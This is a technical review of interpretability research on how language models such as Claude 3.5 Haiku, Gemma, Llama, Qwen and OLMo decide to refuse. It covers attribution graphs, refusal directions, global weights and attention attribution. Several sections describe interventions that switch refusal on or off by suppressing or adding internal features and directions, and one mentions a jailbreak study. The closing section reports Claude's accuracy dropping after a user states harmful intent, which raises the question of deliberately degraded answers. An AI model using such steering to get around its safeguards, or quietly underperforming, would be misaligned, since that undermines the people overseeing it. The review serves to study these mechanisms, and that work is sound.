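Very large factors also produce activations that never occur in normal use. Later layers may then respond to the size of the change, regardless of what the feature represents. When Goel and colleagues intervened on the refusal direction, they controlled for this by comparing it with random directions of the same norm. Interventions on a feature need the same comparison, preferably at several strengths, with the feature's highest natural activation marked on the scale.

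The choice of layers can also exaggerate an effect. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a mechanism exists, but it overstates the mechanism's usual strength. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* avoids a similar problem by using separate questions to validate directions, score edges and select circuits, and by evaluating the final circuit on prompts not used in development. A researcher testing refusal features could choose the layer range and intervention strength on one set of prompts and report results on another.

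### How often the graph predicts correctly

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. They removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much each removal changed the activations of later features, relative to their original values. They then compared these changes with the removed feature's influence on each later feature in the graph.

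The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. A value of 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. Few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse. However, the comparison used absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly predicted which features would rise or fall.

*DifFRACT* reports comparable results from a related test on an image-generating model. It also removed features in the original model, because an internally consistent graph may still mispredict that model's behavior. The 86 target features came from the paper's own case studies, so they aren't an independent sample.

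The local replacement model as a whole is less exact. Ameisen and colleagues compared how it and the original model shift one layer after a change, and measured a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the two shifts. Two shifts of equal length with that similarity would have a normalized squared error of $1 + 1 - 2(0.8) = 0.4$, which is about what they measured. The replacement therefore seems to get the size of the shift about right but its direction wrong by about 37 degrees.

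The direction gradually becomes less accurate over later layers. The size can become extremely inaccurate, possibly because the replacement model keeps the normalization divisors fixed. The largest CLTs did slightly worse on direction than smaller ones, even though they reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately.

These results suggest that graphs are more reliable for short steps than for long paths, and for showing which features matter than how much they matter. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, one path in the graph handles the final digits and another the approximate size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the first path, left the second mostly intact and changed the answer from 95 to 98, which fits adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 you would expect from 6 + 6.

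A path from a request to "I" may cross most of the model's layers, so testing it in sections is safer. The researcher can raise the toxic-mix feature and measure the harmful-request feature's effect on the next step, then raise the harmful-request feature separately and measure refusal. A failure would then point to a particular link.

### Which features to test first

A refusal graph may contain hundreds of features, and the most active ones aren't necessarily the most important. A feature for cleaning products could be very active on the bleach request but contribute almost nothing to the refusal.

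Removal tests by Ameisen and colleagues showed that influence over all paths is a safer basis for choosing features. A 2026 study on Gemma-3-1B also found that graph influence predicts which features govern refusal better than activation strength does. The signs along the path then show whether a highly ranked feature promotes or opposes refusal.

### Making a model refuse harmless requests

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, which grew out of a two-week research sprint, tested features by using them to trigger refusals in Gemma-2-2b-it, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers wrote three harmless requests close to what the model would refuse: a strategy for hugging a person, a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. The model answered all three.

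The study used SAE features instead of transcoder features and did not build attribution graphs. The researchers first measured the model's refusal signal $m$, the projection of its activations onto the refusal direction at layer 15 and the last token of the prompt. They then calculated how sensitive $m$ was to the residual stream at layer 5 and scored each feature $i$ by how well its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ lined up with that sensitivity, summed over the token positions $p$:

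$$g_i = \sum_p \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial \mathbf{x}_p^{(5)}}$$

A high score means adding the feature should push the model towards refusal. The score doesn't include the feature's activation, so features that are inactive on the prompt can also score high.

The researchers added high-scoring features to the prompt's tokens at layer 5, usually at each feature's maximum recorded activation. They did not steer the tokens that the model generated afterwards. The model now refused, and its reasons matched the added feature:

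| Request | Added feature | Reason given for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging a person | Sexual content | The request was for sexually explicit material |
| Hugging a person | Domination | Hugging without consent is assault |
| Experiment on bacteria | Infectious disease | The pathogen could be dangerous |
| Payment from a client | Scam | Scamming people is illegal and harmful |
| Payment from a client | Hiding | Concealing the origin of money is often illegal |

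Adding the refusal direction itself also produced refusals, but with more general explanations. In the bacteria example, the model cited safety and ethics. The difference suggests that the upstream features changed how the model interpreted the request as well as whether it answered.

When the researchers varied the strength of features for the hugging request, the top three had their largest effect on the refusal signal at strengths of about 10 to 30, close to their natural maximum. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect. The features with the most negative scores were for social gestures, farewells and greetings, which fit a harmless reading of a hug.

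This is good evidence that these features can cause refusal at plausible strengths, though one feature, for apocalyptic themes, needed 1.5 times its maximum activation. The published responses cover only three of the top five features for each request, and they leave out the payment request's highest-ranked feature, which is labeled "dangerous". Three handwritten prompts are too few to show how often the method works, and the choice of layer 5 was arbitrary.

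The reasons the model gives for refusing are weaker evidence than the change in the refusal signal. A commenter on the post argued that a model may decide to refuse first and make up a justification afterwards. The added feature could also affect the wording separately from the decision to refuse, because the model can still attend to it in the prompt when generating later tokens.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses these features when it refuses real requests for help with bioweapons or fraud. The researchers suspected that their gradient would be less informative on such requests, where the refusal signal may already be saturated. To test this use directly, a researcher can take a feature from the attribution graph of a refused request and add it to the harmless version at the activation it had when the model refused. If the later features and the probability of refusal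 rise as predicted, and random features of the same norm have little effect, the evidence for the path is much stronger.

### Features that did not fire

Inactive features normally have no nodes in an attribution graph, so the graph can show why a model refused but often can't show why it didn't refuse. Suppose someone asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). With invented numbers, the word "kill" contributes 3 to the preactivation of a harmful-request feature, and a programming feature contributes −4. The total is −1, so the harmful-request feature stays off. The graph of the model's helpful answer contains neither that feature nor any sign that the programming feature suppressed it.

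If the researcher already suspects the harmful-request feature, they can add it to the graph as a target, and its incoming edges will show the 3 and the −4. They can then test the prediction on the harmless question by setting the programming feature to zero. This should raise the harmful-request feature's preactivation to 3, and the model may start to refuse.

Finding the right inactive feature is harder, because a large transcoder has millions of them. Ameisen and colleagues used paired prompts to find missing "can't answer" features, and the same method suits refusals. The researcher would pair a request that the model refuses with a similar one that it answers. In the Python example, the second prompt could ask how to kill a neighbor. The harmful-request feature would appear in that prompt's graph, and the researcher could then activate it on the first prompt.

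The harmful and harmless prompts should otherwise differ as little as possible, because any extra difference adds irrelevant features to the comparison. "Process" and "neighbor" also differ in whether they refer to a person, so a feature for people would stand out even if it had nothing to do with refusal. Comparing several pairs with different wording helps separate such features from those involved in refusal, and raising each candidate feature's activation on the harmless prompt shows which ones affect the response.

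Comparing pairs of prompts still misses a feature that is suppressed in both. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if the researcher removed just one other feature. The harmful-request feature in the Python example meets this condition. Looking for features that often fire together would be less useful, because a feature will rarely be active at the same time as one it reliably suppresses.

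## The refusal path found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the request to the first word of the reply, tested the trace with interventions, and then looked for the same kinds of feature across 200 other harmful requests. They used a CLT with 30 million features. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Their refusal graphs therefore show that a mechanism exists in Claude, but not how often Claude uses it.

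Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and the refusal path in current models may differ from the one described here. As of October 2026, no attribution graph of a refusal in a later Claude model appears to be public.

### From "bleach" and "ammonia" to "I"

The request was for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The earliest features in the graph respond to single words, such as "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia". A group of features further along responds to the dangers of mixing the two chemicals and to related household products like vinegar. The danger isn't mentioned in the request, so that knowledge has to come from Claude.

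The rest of the path is a chain of three groups of features. Features for a harmful request from a human activate features for an assistant that should refuse, and these activate features that promote "I" as the first word of a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues caution that the boundaries between the groups are fuzzy. Other features recognize the chat format, in which a human has made a request and the assistant has to respond.

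The graph also contains features for an assistant warning its user. A warning would be a sensible response to this request, but features for the assistant's role and for refusal suppress the warning features through negative edges. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training pushed Claude so strongly towards "I apologize, but" that it now opens this way instead of giving a warning.

### Suppressing each part of the path

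To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed three groups of features, one group at a time, and recorded Claude's reply when it always chose the most likely next token. They had labeled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

| Suppressed features | Effect on other features | Claude's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The refusal chain and the warning features weaken | Complies with the request, but eventually adds a warning |
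| Harmful request | Immediate refusal weakens, while knowledge of the danger remains | Resembles a public safety announcement more than an advertisement |
| Human and assistant context | Refusal weakens, and the warning features are free to act | Warns the user immediately |

The late warning in the first reply appears because the researchers suppressed the danger features only on the prompt. The words "bleach" and "ammonia" in Claude's own reply could therefore activate them again.

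The second result is the most relevant to whether refusals share a circuit. With the harmful-request features suppressed, Claude stopped refusing but still warned that the mixture was dangerous. If those features represented only chemical danger, suppressing them should have removed the warning too. Claude apparently represents the chemical danger separately from the judgment that it should decline.

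The third result confirms a less obvious part of the graph, its negative edges. Suppressing the chat context weakened the features that normally inhibit the warning, so Claude warned of the danger instead of continuing the text like an ordinary advertisement. One of the published completions opens with "WARNING: DO NOT MIX BLEACH AND AMMONIA!" and lists respiratory damage and chemical burns among the possible injuries.

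Lindsey and colleagues call these interventions ablations, but they set the features to −2 or −3 times their original activations. Interventions this strong may exaggerate the features' usual importance. Each intervention also has only one reply, and all the replies are to the same request.

### A direct request for a bomb

Lindsey and colleagues built a second refusal graph as a baseline for studying a jailbreak. The prompt asked directly how to make a bomb. Claude declined in a sentence beginning with "I" and suggested that anyone struggling with thoughts of violence speak to a counselor or someone they trust.

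In this graph, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which lead to features for dangerous weapon requests. The weapon-request features, together with features for the chat format and for requests in general, then activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which promotes "I".

| Stage | Bleach and ammonia | Bomb |
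|---|---|---|
| Words | "clean", "bleach", "ammonia" | "make", "bomb" |
| Subject | Dangers of mixing the chemicals | Weapons, making a bomb |
| Request within one harm domain | None in the simplified graph | Dangerous weapon requests |
| Request across domains | Harmful requests | Harmful requests |
| Output | Refusal, then "I" | Refusal, then "I" |

The weapon-request features fall between the two main categories, harm-concept features and general harmful-request features. They respond to requests, but only to requests about weapons. If other domains have similar features, refusals may converge in several steps instead of at a single point.

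Both graphs contain a group labeled "harmful requests", but the researchers assembled the groups by hand for each graph, so the two may contain different features. They do not report how many features the two groups share, so the matching label does not establish that the two refusals pass through the same features.

Another experiment tested the step from recognizing the subject, bombs, to recognizing a harmful request. In the jailbreak, Claude worked out the word "bomb" from a puzzle and wrote it without refusing. Lindsey and colleagues then activated a "make a bomb" feature on that word, at ten times the activation it had later in the reply. This activated harmful-request features, and Claude could refuse immediately. When they instead activated features for the word "bomb" in more general contexts, the probability of an immediate refusal rose from almost nothing to only 6%, even though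 they tried a range of strengths.

Activating the harmful-request features therefore took both the mention of a weapon and the intention to make one. This may be why the model doesn't have to refuse a question about the history of bombs.

### Global weights

Each of these graphs describes one prompt. To find out what else feeds into a harmful-request feature, Lindsey and colleagues used global weights, which estimate how strongly features interact in general.

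The starting point is the virtual weight between two features at the same token position. For a source feature $i$ in layer $\ell_i$ and a target feature $j$ in a later layer $\ell_j$, it is

$$V_{ij} = \left(\sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell_i\to\ell}\right)^{\!\top} W_{\text{enc},j}^{\ell_j}$$

The sum includes everything the source writes before the target reads. It is calculated like an edge in an attribution graph, but it leaves out the source's activation and the routes through attention because both change with the prompt. The result depends only on the CLT's weights.

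The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share a much smaller residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight between them. That weight can be large even if the two features are never active together, in which case it has no effect on the model's behavior. In the 18-layer research model, for example, many of the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

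Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) reduces this problem by taking into account how often features are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation on the tokens where the target is active, weighted by the target's activation.

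Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful-request feature has an activation of 4 on ten tokens out of a thousand and is inactive on the rest. An assassination feature has an activation of 3 on two of those ten tokens and is inactive on the other eight, so its average over the ten is 0.6. A knitting-pattern feature is inactive on all ten, and a polite-question feature has an activation of 10 on all ten.

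| Source feature | Virtual weight | Average activation with the target | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassination | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Knitting patterns | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite questions | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 |

Knitting would appear to be the most important input to the harmful-request feature if inputs were ranked by virtual weight. TWERA correctly removes it, but also ranks polite questions above assassination, even though their virtual weight is only a tenth of assassination's. The same thing happens in real models, where some connections with extremely small virtual weights have high TWERA values because their features are often active together.

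TWERA also understates suppression. A feature that reliably switches off the harmful-request feature will rarely be active at the same time as it, so its TWERA will be close to zero however negative its virtual weight is. Virtual weights also leave out attention, so if a harm-concept feature on the word "bomb" affects a harmful-request feature only at a later token, TWERA misses the connection.

When Lindsey and colleagues published their study, there was only suggestive evidence that Claude's unused virtual weights were interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a follow-up from Anthropic, demonstrates such interference in a one-layer transformer. The model's 2.9 million parameters expanded into about 331 million virtual weights. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output promoted "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text.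 Whenever this weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse.

Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on that model's output increased its loss, or prediction error, by only 0.01 nats. The follow-up uses TWERA as a rough proxy for a weight's effect on the output, assuming that large effects inside the model carry through to the end. But even a more direct measure of that effect ranked some harmful weights among the helpful ones. A high TWERA value in Claude is therefore a good reason to investigate a connection, but confirming it still requires an intervention.

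### Tracing both ways from a harmful-request feature

Lindsey and colleagues started from a general harmful-request feature and followed the TWERA weights upstream. They often found features for particular harms, and their three published examples are assassination, criminals and blackmail. These features were not specific to human-assistant conversations.

This is more direct evidence of convergence than the two graphs provide, because several harm concepts lead to the same individual feature, not just to groups with the same label. The result also agrees with *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, which used a different method and found that a feature for sexual content most influenced whether a model refused a prompt about hugging.

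TWERA's weak point is that it depends on which features are active together. A request for help with an assassination will activate both the assassination feature and the harmful-request feature, whether or not one causes the other. A researcher could test for a causal link by activating the assassination feature in a harmless prompt and checking whether the harmful-request feature also activates, then doing the same with the blackmail feature.

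Lindsey and colleagues followed the weights downstream to refusal features deeper in the model. To corroborate this, they generated attribution graphs for 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests for testing refusals, and ranked features by average influence across the graphs. Several dozen were consistently influential when Claude refused, and these were also strongly connected to one another in the global weights.

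A few dozen of the 30 million features recur, so Claude is unlikely to have an entirely separate circuit for every kind of refusal. But these features may be mostly near the output, where some sharing is expected anyway. It is unclear whether features further upstream also recur.

An average can't show whether a feature is shared across harm domains or specific to one. Suppose 50 of the 200 prompts were about weapons. A shared feature with an influence of 0.1 on every prompt would have the same average as a weapons-specific feature with an influence of 0.4 on those 50 prompts and zero on the rest. The word "consistently" suggests that the features were judged on more than their average, but the paper gives no threshold for it and doesn't break the results down by harm domain.

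Lindsey and colleagues examined what the recurring features write to the residual stream. The features' decoder vectors cluster weakly into several semantic groups. They take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier, which would measure every request along one direction and refuse above some threshold. They connect it to work describing refusal as a cone, a range of directions that can each produce a refusal.

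The groups could correspond to harm domains, in which case some separation between domains would persist deep into the model. They could also correspond to different ways of declining, such as apologizing or citing the law, that Claude uses for many subjects. The researchers don't establish which in discussing the groups.

### Did finetuning connect the harm concepts?

Harm-concept features are active mostly on text that resembles pretraining data, while harmful-request features are active mostly in conversations where a human asks for something inappropriate. The harm-concept features provide positive input to the harmful-request features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this structure arose because Claude learned many separate categories of harm during pretraining, and finetuning then connected them to general harmful-request features, which trigger the refusal.

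On this account, assassination and blackmail would each have their own upstream features but share the later part of the path. This would also explain how a model could recognize a danger without refusing to help with it. If finetuning included few examples of a kind of harm, the model might have a concept of that harm that is only weakly connected to refusal.

Dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contain few refusal features, which fits this account. This is weak support, though, because such dictionaries could lack those features even if the model had them.

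*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that models can already refuse some harmful requests after pretraining alone. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model's refusal direction could also be used to cause or bypass refusals in the base model, so in these models at least, refusal was partly present before finetuning.

The hypothesis could be modified to fit this, since pretraining might produce some weak connections between harm concepts and refusal, which finetuning then strengthens and extends. To test this, researchers would need to match features between the base and finetuned versions of a model. If the modified hypothesis is right, the harm-concept features should be similar in both, but their connections to harmful-request features should be much stronger after finetuning. Lindsey and colleagues studied only the finished model, so the hypothesis remains an inference from what the features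 respond to.

### Refusals from ignorance

Claude also declines to answer when it lacks the information, but through a different mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and its reply began "I apologize", with a probability of 99.7% on "I".

The central features in this graph are the "can't answer" features, which respond when an assistant lacks information or disputes the premise of a question. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt activate them directly, so declining seems to be Claude's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. Sports features push Claude towards naming a sport, but too weakly to make it name one.

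When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. All of these features suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball".

Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words that expressed uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question never caused a refusal, even at strengths that broke the model's output. The successful interventions needed activations far above natural levels, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

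The default can fail when Claude recognizes a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he didn't write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, Claude eventually declined.

Claude refuses in the bleach example because features for danger and harmful requests become active, whereas it refuses in the Batkin example because nothing switches off the default refusal. A harmless question could therefore still lead to a refusal if the "known answer" features failed to activate, and correcting a harmful-request feature would not fix this.

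A refusal from ignorance, such as the Batkin one, is a useful control for comparing harm domains because it also starts with "I apologize". Features that appear in the weapons, fraud and Batkin refusals probably relate to the chat format or the wording of an apology, while those that appear only in the weapons and fraud refusals are better candidates for a shared response to harm.

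## How harm recognition reaches the refusal: token positions and attention

When Claude refuses to explain how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" is in the user's message, but the model produces the "I" that begins its refusal several tokens later, after the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. Only attention can carry information about the bomb between these positions, and an attribution graph doesn't explain why attention reads from one word instead of another.

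### Harmfulness in the request, refusal in the template

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token after it, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. They studied three chat models. They first deleted the template tokens after the instruction and measured how often the models still refused harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set.

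| Model | Refusals with the template tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Refusal depends considerably on these template tokens, but even Llama 3 refused more than half of the requests without them. Part of the drop in refusals may come from the unfamiliar format, since chat training uses the template.

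To find out what each position represents, the researchers needed requests whose harmfulness and outcome disagree. They used harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At each layer $l$, they compared a request's activations $\mathbf{h}^l$ with two averages, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered:

$$s^l = \cos\!\left(\mathbf{h}^l, \boldsymbol{\mu}^l_{\text{refused harmful}}\right) - \cos\!\left(\mathbf{h}^l, \boldsymbol{\mu}^l_{\text{answered harmless}}\right)$$

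At the last instruction token, the model's representation of a request resembled the average for its true category, even when the model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, the harmful requests it had answered resembled the harmless average, and the harmless requests it had refused resembled the harmful average. The model can therefore represent a request as harmless at one token and be about to refuse it a few tokens later.

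Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last template token. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and the refusal direction is the difference between those for refused and answered requests. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 caused refusals 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 always did. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

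Since both directions cause refusals, the researchers designed a reply-inversion test in which the two should produce opposite answers. They followed a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. If a direction makes the request seem more harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If it only makes the model more likely to decline, the answer should stay "No".

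In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually did not. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) later tried to repeat the test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. Adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B, but it flipped none of Llama's replies in a stricter run that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same norm. The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

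Claude's refusal of the scrambled malware request is consistent with this division, because the refusal-related features were active only after the user's message ended.

### Different layers as well as different tokens

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found a similar separation between layers in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. Nearly every layer has 128 smaller networks, called experts, instead of a single MLP, and the model sends each token to a few of them. The researchers used 100 malicious requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart, in English and five Indian languages.

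They measured a harm direction from the prompts and a refusal direction from the model's verdicts. The harm direction distinguished refused from answered requests best at layer 9 of 19, but only moderately, with the two groups about one standard deviation apart. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal came much later, growing in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last. Some of that growth is expected because the residual stream tends to grow with depth. The change pointed in a different direction from the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer.

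The link between harm recognition and refusal depended on generated text. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction once, at layer 10, refusal tokens became more likely in the prediction read off at that layer, but the effect disappeared by the output. When they added it again at every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the malicious requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Random directions of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time.

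In Sarvam-30B, a refusal forms over many tokens, so a graph of one token can contain only part of it. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers did not test whether refusals also form over many tokens in models that answer directly.

They also estimated which components raise the refusal token's logit. In the last layer, the experts contributed +9.5 and attention −8.9, so attention lowered the logit almost as much as the experts raised it. Halving that attention layer's output made the model refuse 54% of the malicious requests it had previously answered, with little loss of fluency. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model, the experts and attention counteracted each other just as strongly, though in different layers. Attention can evidently both deliver the harm signal and weaken the refusal that follows.

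### What the refusal depends on in four models

Reblitz-Richardson examined whether refusal in four open models depends on a narrow signal that something is harmful or on everything the model represents about right and wrong. In all four, activations at the template token just before the reply varied along only about 9 to 15 dimensions. At positions within the request, they varied along more than 33 in the three models with published figures. Any information from the request has to fit into the smaller number of dimensions at the template token.

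The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of matched requests that call for opposite moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the model's run on the other request in the pair, and measured how far this shifted the model towards refusal and towards a different moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations along a few directions for moral content, and calculated what fraction of the full effect remained.

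| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying moral directions beyond the third kept changing the judgment but had no further effect on refusal. A single harm direction, measured separately, reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on harm and only slightly on other moral content.

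The experiment supports this only in part. The harm direction explains only about a third of the effect on refusal. The estimated difference between judgment and refusal has a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. In a separate test, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, so the experiment measured activity along the refusal direction more than actual refusals.

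The other models differed:

| Model | What refusal appears to depend on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Mainly harm | Copied activations, 42 pairs |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mainly harm | Correlation only |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than one harm direction, but how much more is unclear | Copied activations, 19 pairs |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content | Copied activations at layer 12 |

In Llama, moral content reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, so refusal depended on it as much as judgment did. Refusal was also determined earlier in Llama than in OLMo. Removing harmful content from the activations consistently lowered Llama's refusal signal only before about layer 15, while in OLMo it still lowered the signal at the later layer where the researcher measured refusal. A graph from one of these models is therefore weak evidence about how another refuses.

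The signal also reaches the template token through many attention heads, so a researcher probably won't find a single "harm head" in a refusal graph. In OLMo, the most important head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. None of the top ten simply copied a harm signal. MLPs supplied 38% of what the model wrote at that position.

### What frozen attention leaves out

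Because circuit-tracer freezes attention patterns, a feature that influenced where a head read from gets no credit for it.

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues think its main role may be to direct attention to the other words.

The same could happen in a refusal. Suppose a head at the start of the assistant's turn attends to "ammonia" because a toxic-mix feature is active there. The graph shows the information that feature sent through the head, but not that the feature caused the head to attend to "ammonia".

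### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out a method for explaining where a head attends. A head gives every available position a score, and a softmax over the scores produces the attention pattern. The score depends on the residual vector $\mathbf{x}_q$ at the position doing the reading, called the query side, and the residual vector $\mathbf{x}_k$ at the position it might read from, called the key side:

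$$s = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ is fixed for each head. An SAE can rewrite each residual vector as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of features, with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ and directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left(\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{d}_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

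This is query-key attribution. In the following invented example, a head at the start of the assistant's turn scores the word "ammonia":

| Query feature (activation) | Key feature (activation) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request awaiting a reply (2) | Toxic mix (3) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Request awaiting a reply (2) | Household chemical (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Start of a turn (1) | Toxic mix (3) | 0 | 0 |
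| Start of a turn (1) | Household chemical (1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Biases and errors | | | 0.2 |

The total score for "ammonia" is 3.0, and most of it comes from one pair. If the only other position has a score of 1, "ammonia" gets $e^3/(e^3+e^1) \approx 0.88$ of the attention. Without the toxic-mix feature, its score would be 0.6 and its share of the attention about 0.40.

The household-chemical feature acts through the same head, so its effect would also fall by more than half. Because attention is frozen at 0.88, the graph attributes all of that effect to the household-chemical feature and so understates how much the refusal depends on the toxic-mix feature.

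The researcher also needs to know which heads matter for a given edge. If $\mathbf{v}_s$ and $\mathbf{v}_t$ are the source and target features' directions, Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's share of the edge, its head loading, as

$$L_h = \alpha_h \, \left(a_t \mathbf{v}_t\right)^{\top} W_{OV}^{h} \left(a_s \mathbf{v}_s\right)$$

where $\alpha_h$ is how strongly head $h$ attends from the target's position to the source's, the matrix $W_{OV}^{h}$ determines what the head copies, and $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two features' activations.

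This is impractical in a transcoder graph because an edge can cross many layers, and information can pass through a different head in each. With eight heads per layer and the option of skipping attention, ten layers allow $9^{10}$ routes, or about 3.5 billion. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and connecting features only between neighboring layers, so each edge passes through at most one head at a time. However, the steps through MLPs are then no longer linear, so the results may apply only to the prompt under study.

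One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The original attribution graph had a direct edge from the "B" in the question to the "B" in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, but this edge does not explain why the model chose B. Query-key attribution showed that the responsible heads attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to a wrong option.

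Interventions on attention can be hard to interpret because heads compensate for one another. In another prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to alter the answer. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they could alter it by changing fewer than half as many. In OLMo, 67 heads contribute to refusal, so changing one or two might have no visible effect even if the explanation is correct.

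Query-key attribution also explains individual attention scores rather than the final attention pattern. A head may read from "ammonia" because other positions scored low, so the researcher has to inspect those scores too, and the method can't yet pick out the important ones automatically. Many models also add information about word order inside the attention layer, and residual stream features don't capture it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead identifies features directly in a head's query and key spaces. Like query-key attribution, its method can measure how much each feature contributes to a score and how much of the score remains unexplained.

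### The "refuse and redirect" feature

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) uses query-key attribution to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question after the user has announced a harmful purpose, a behavior related to refusal. The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions. Claude answered all of them correctly when they were asked alone, but only 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came first.

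Guessing between two options would give about 50% accuracy. If Claude were reliably withholding the correct answer, accuracy should be close to zero, so the result looks more like Claude's choice was disrupted than like it was consistently hiding the answer.

The evidence counted against two of the three explanations the researchers considered. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, which suggests that the harmful context doesn't change which answer the model represents as correct. The attention heads that normally select the answer were often already attending to the wrong option, which counts against the explanation that they select the correct option as usual and a later layer reverses the choice.

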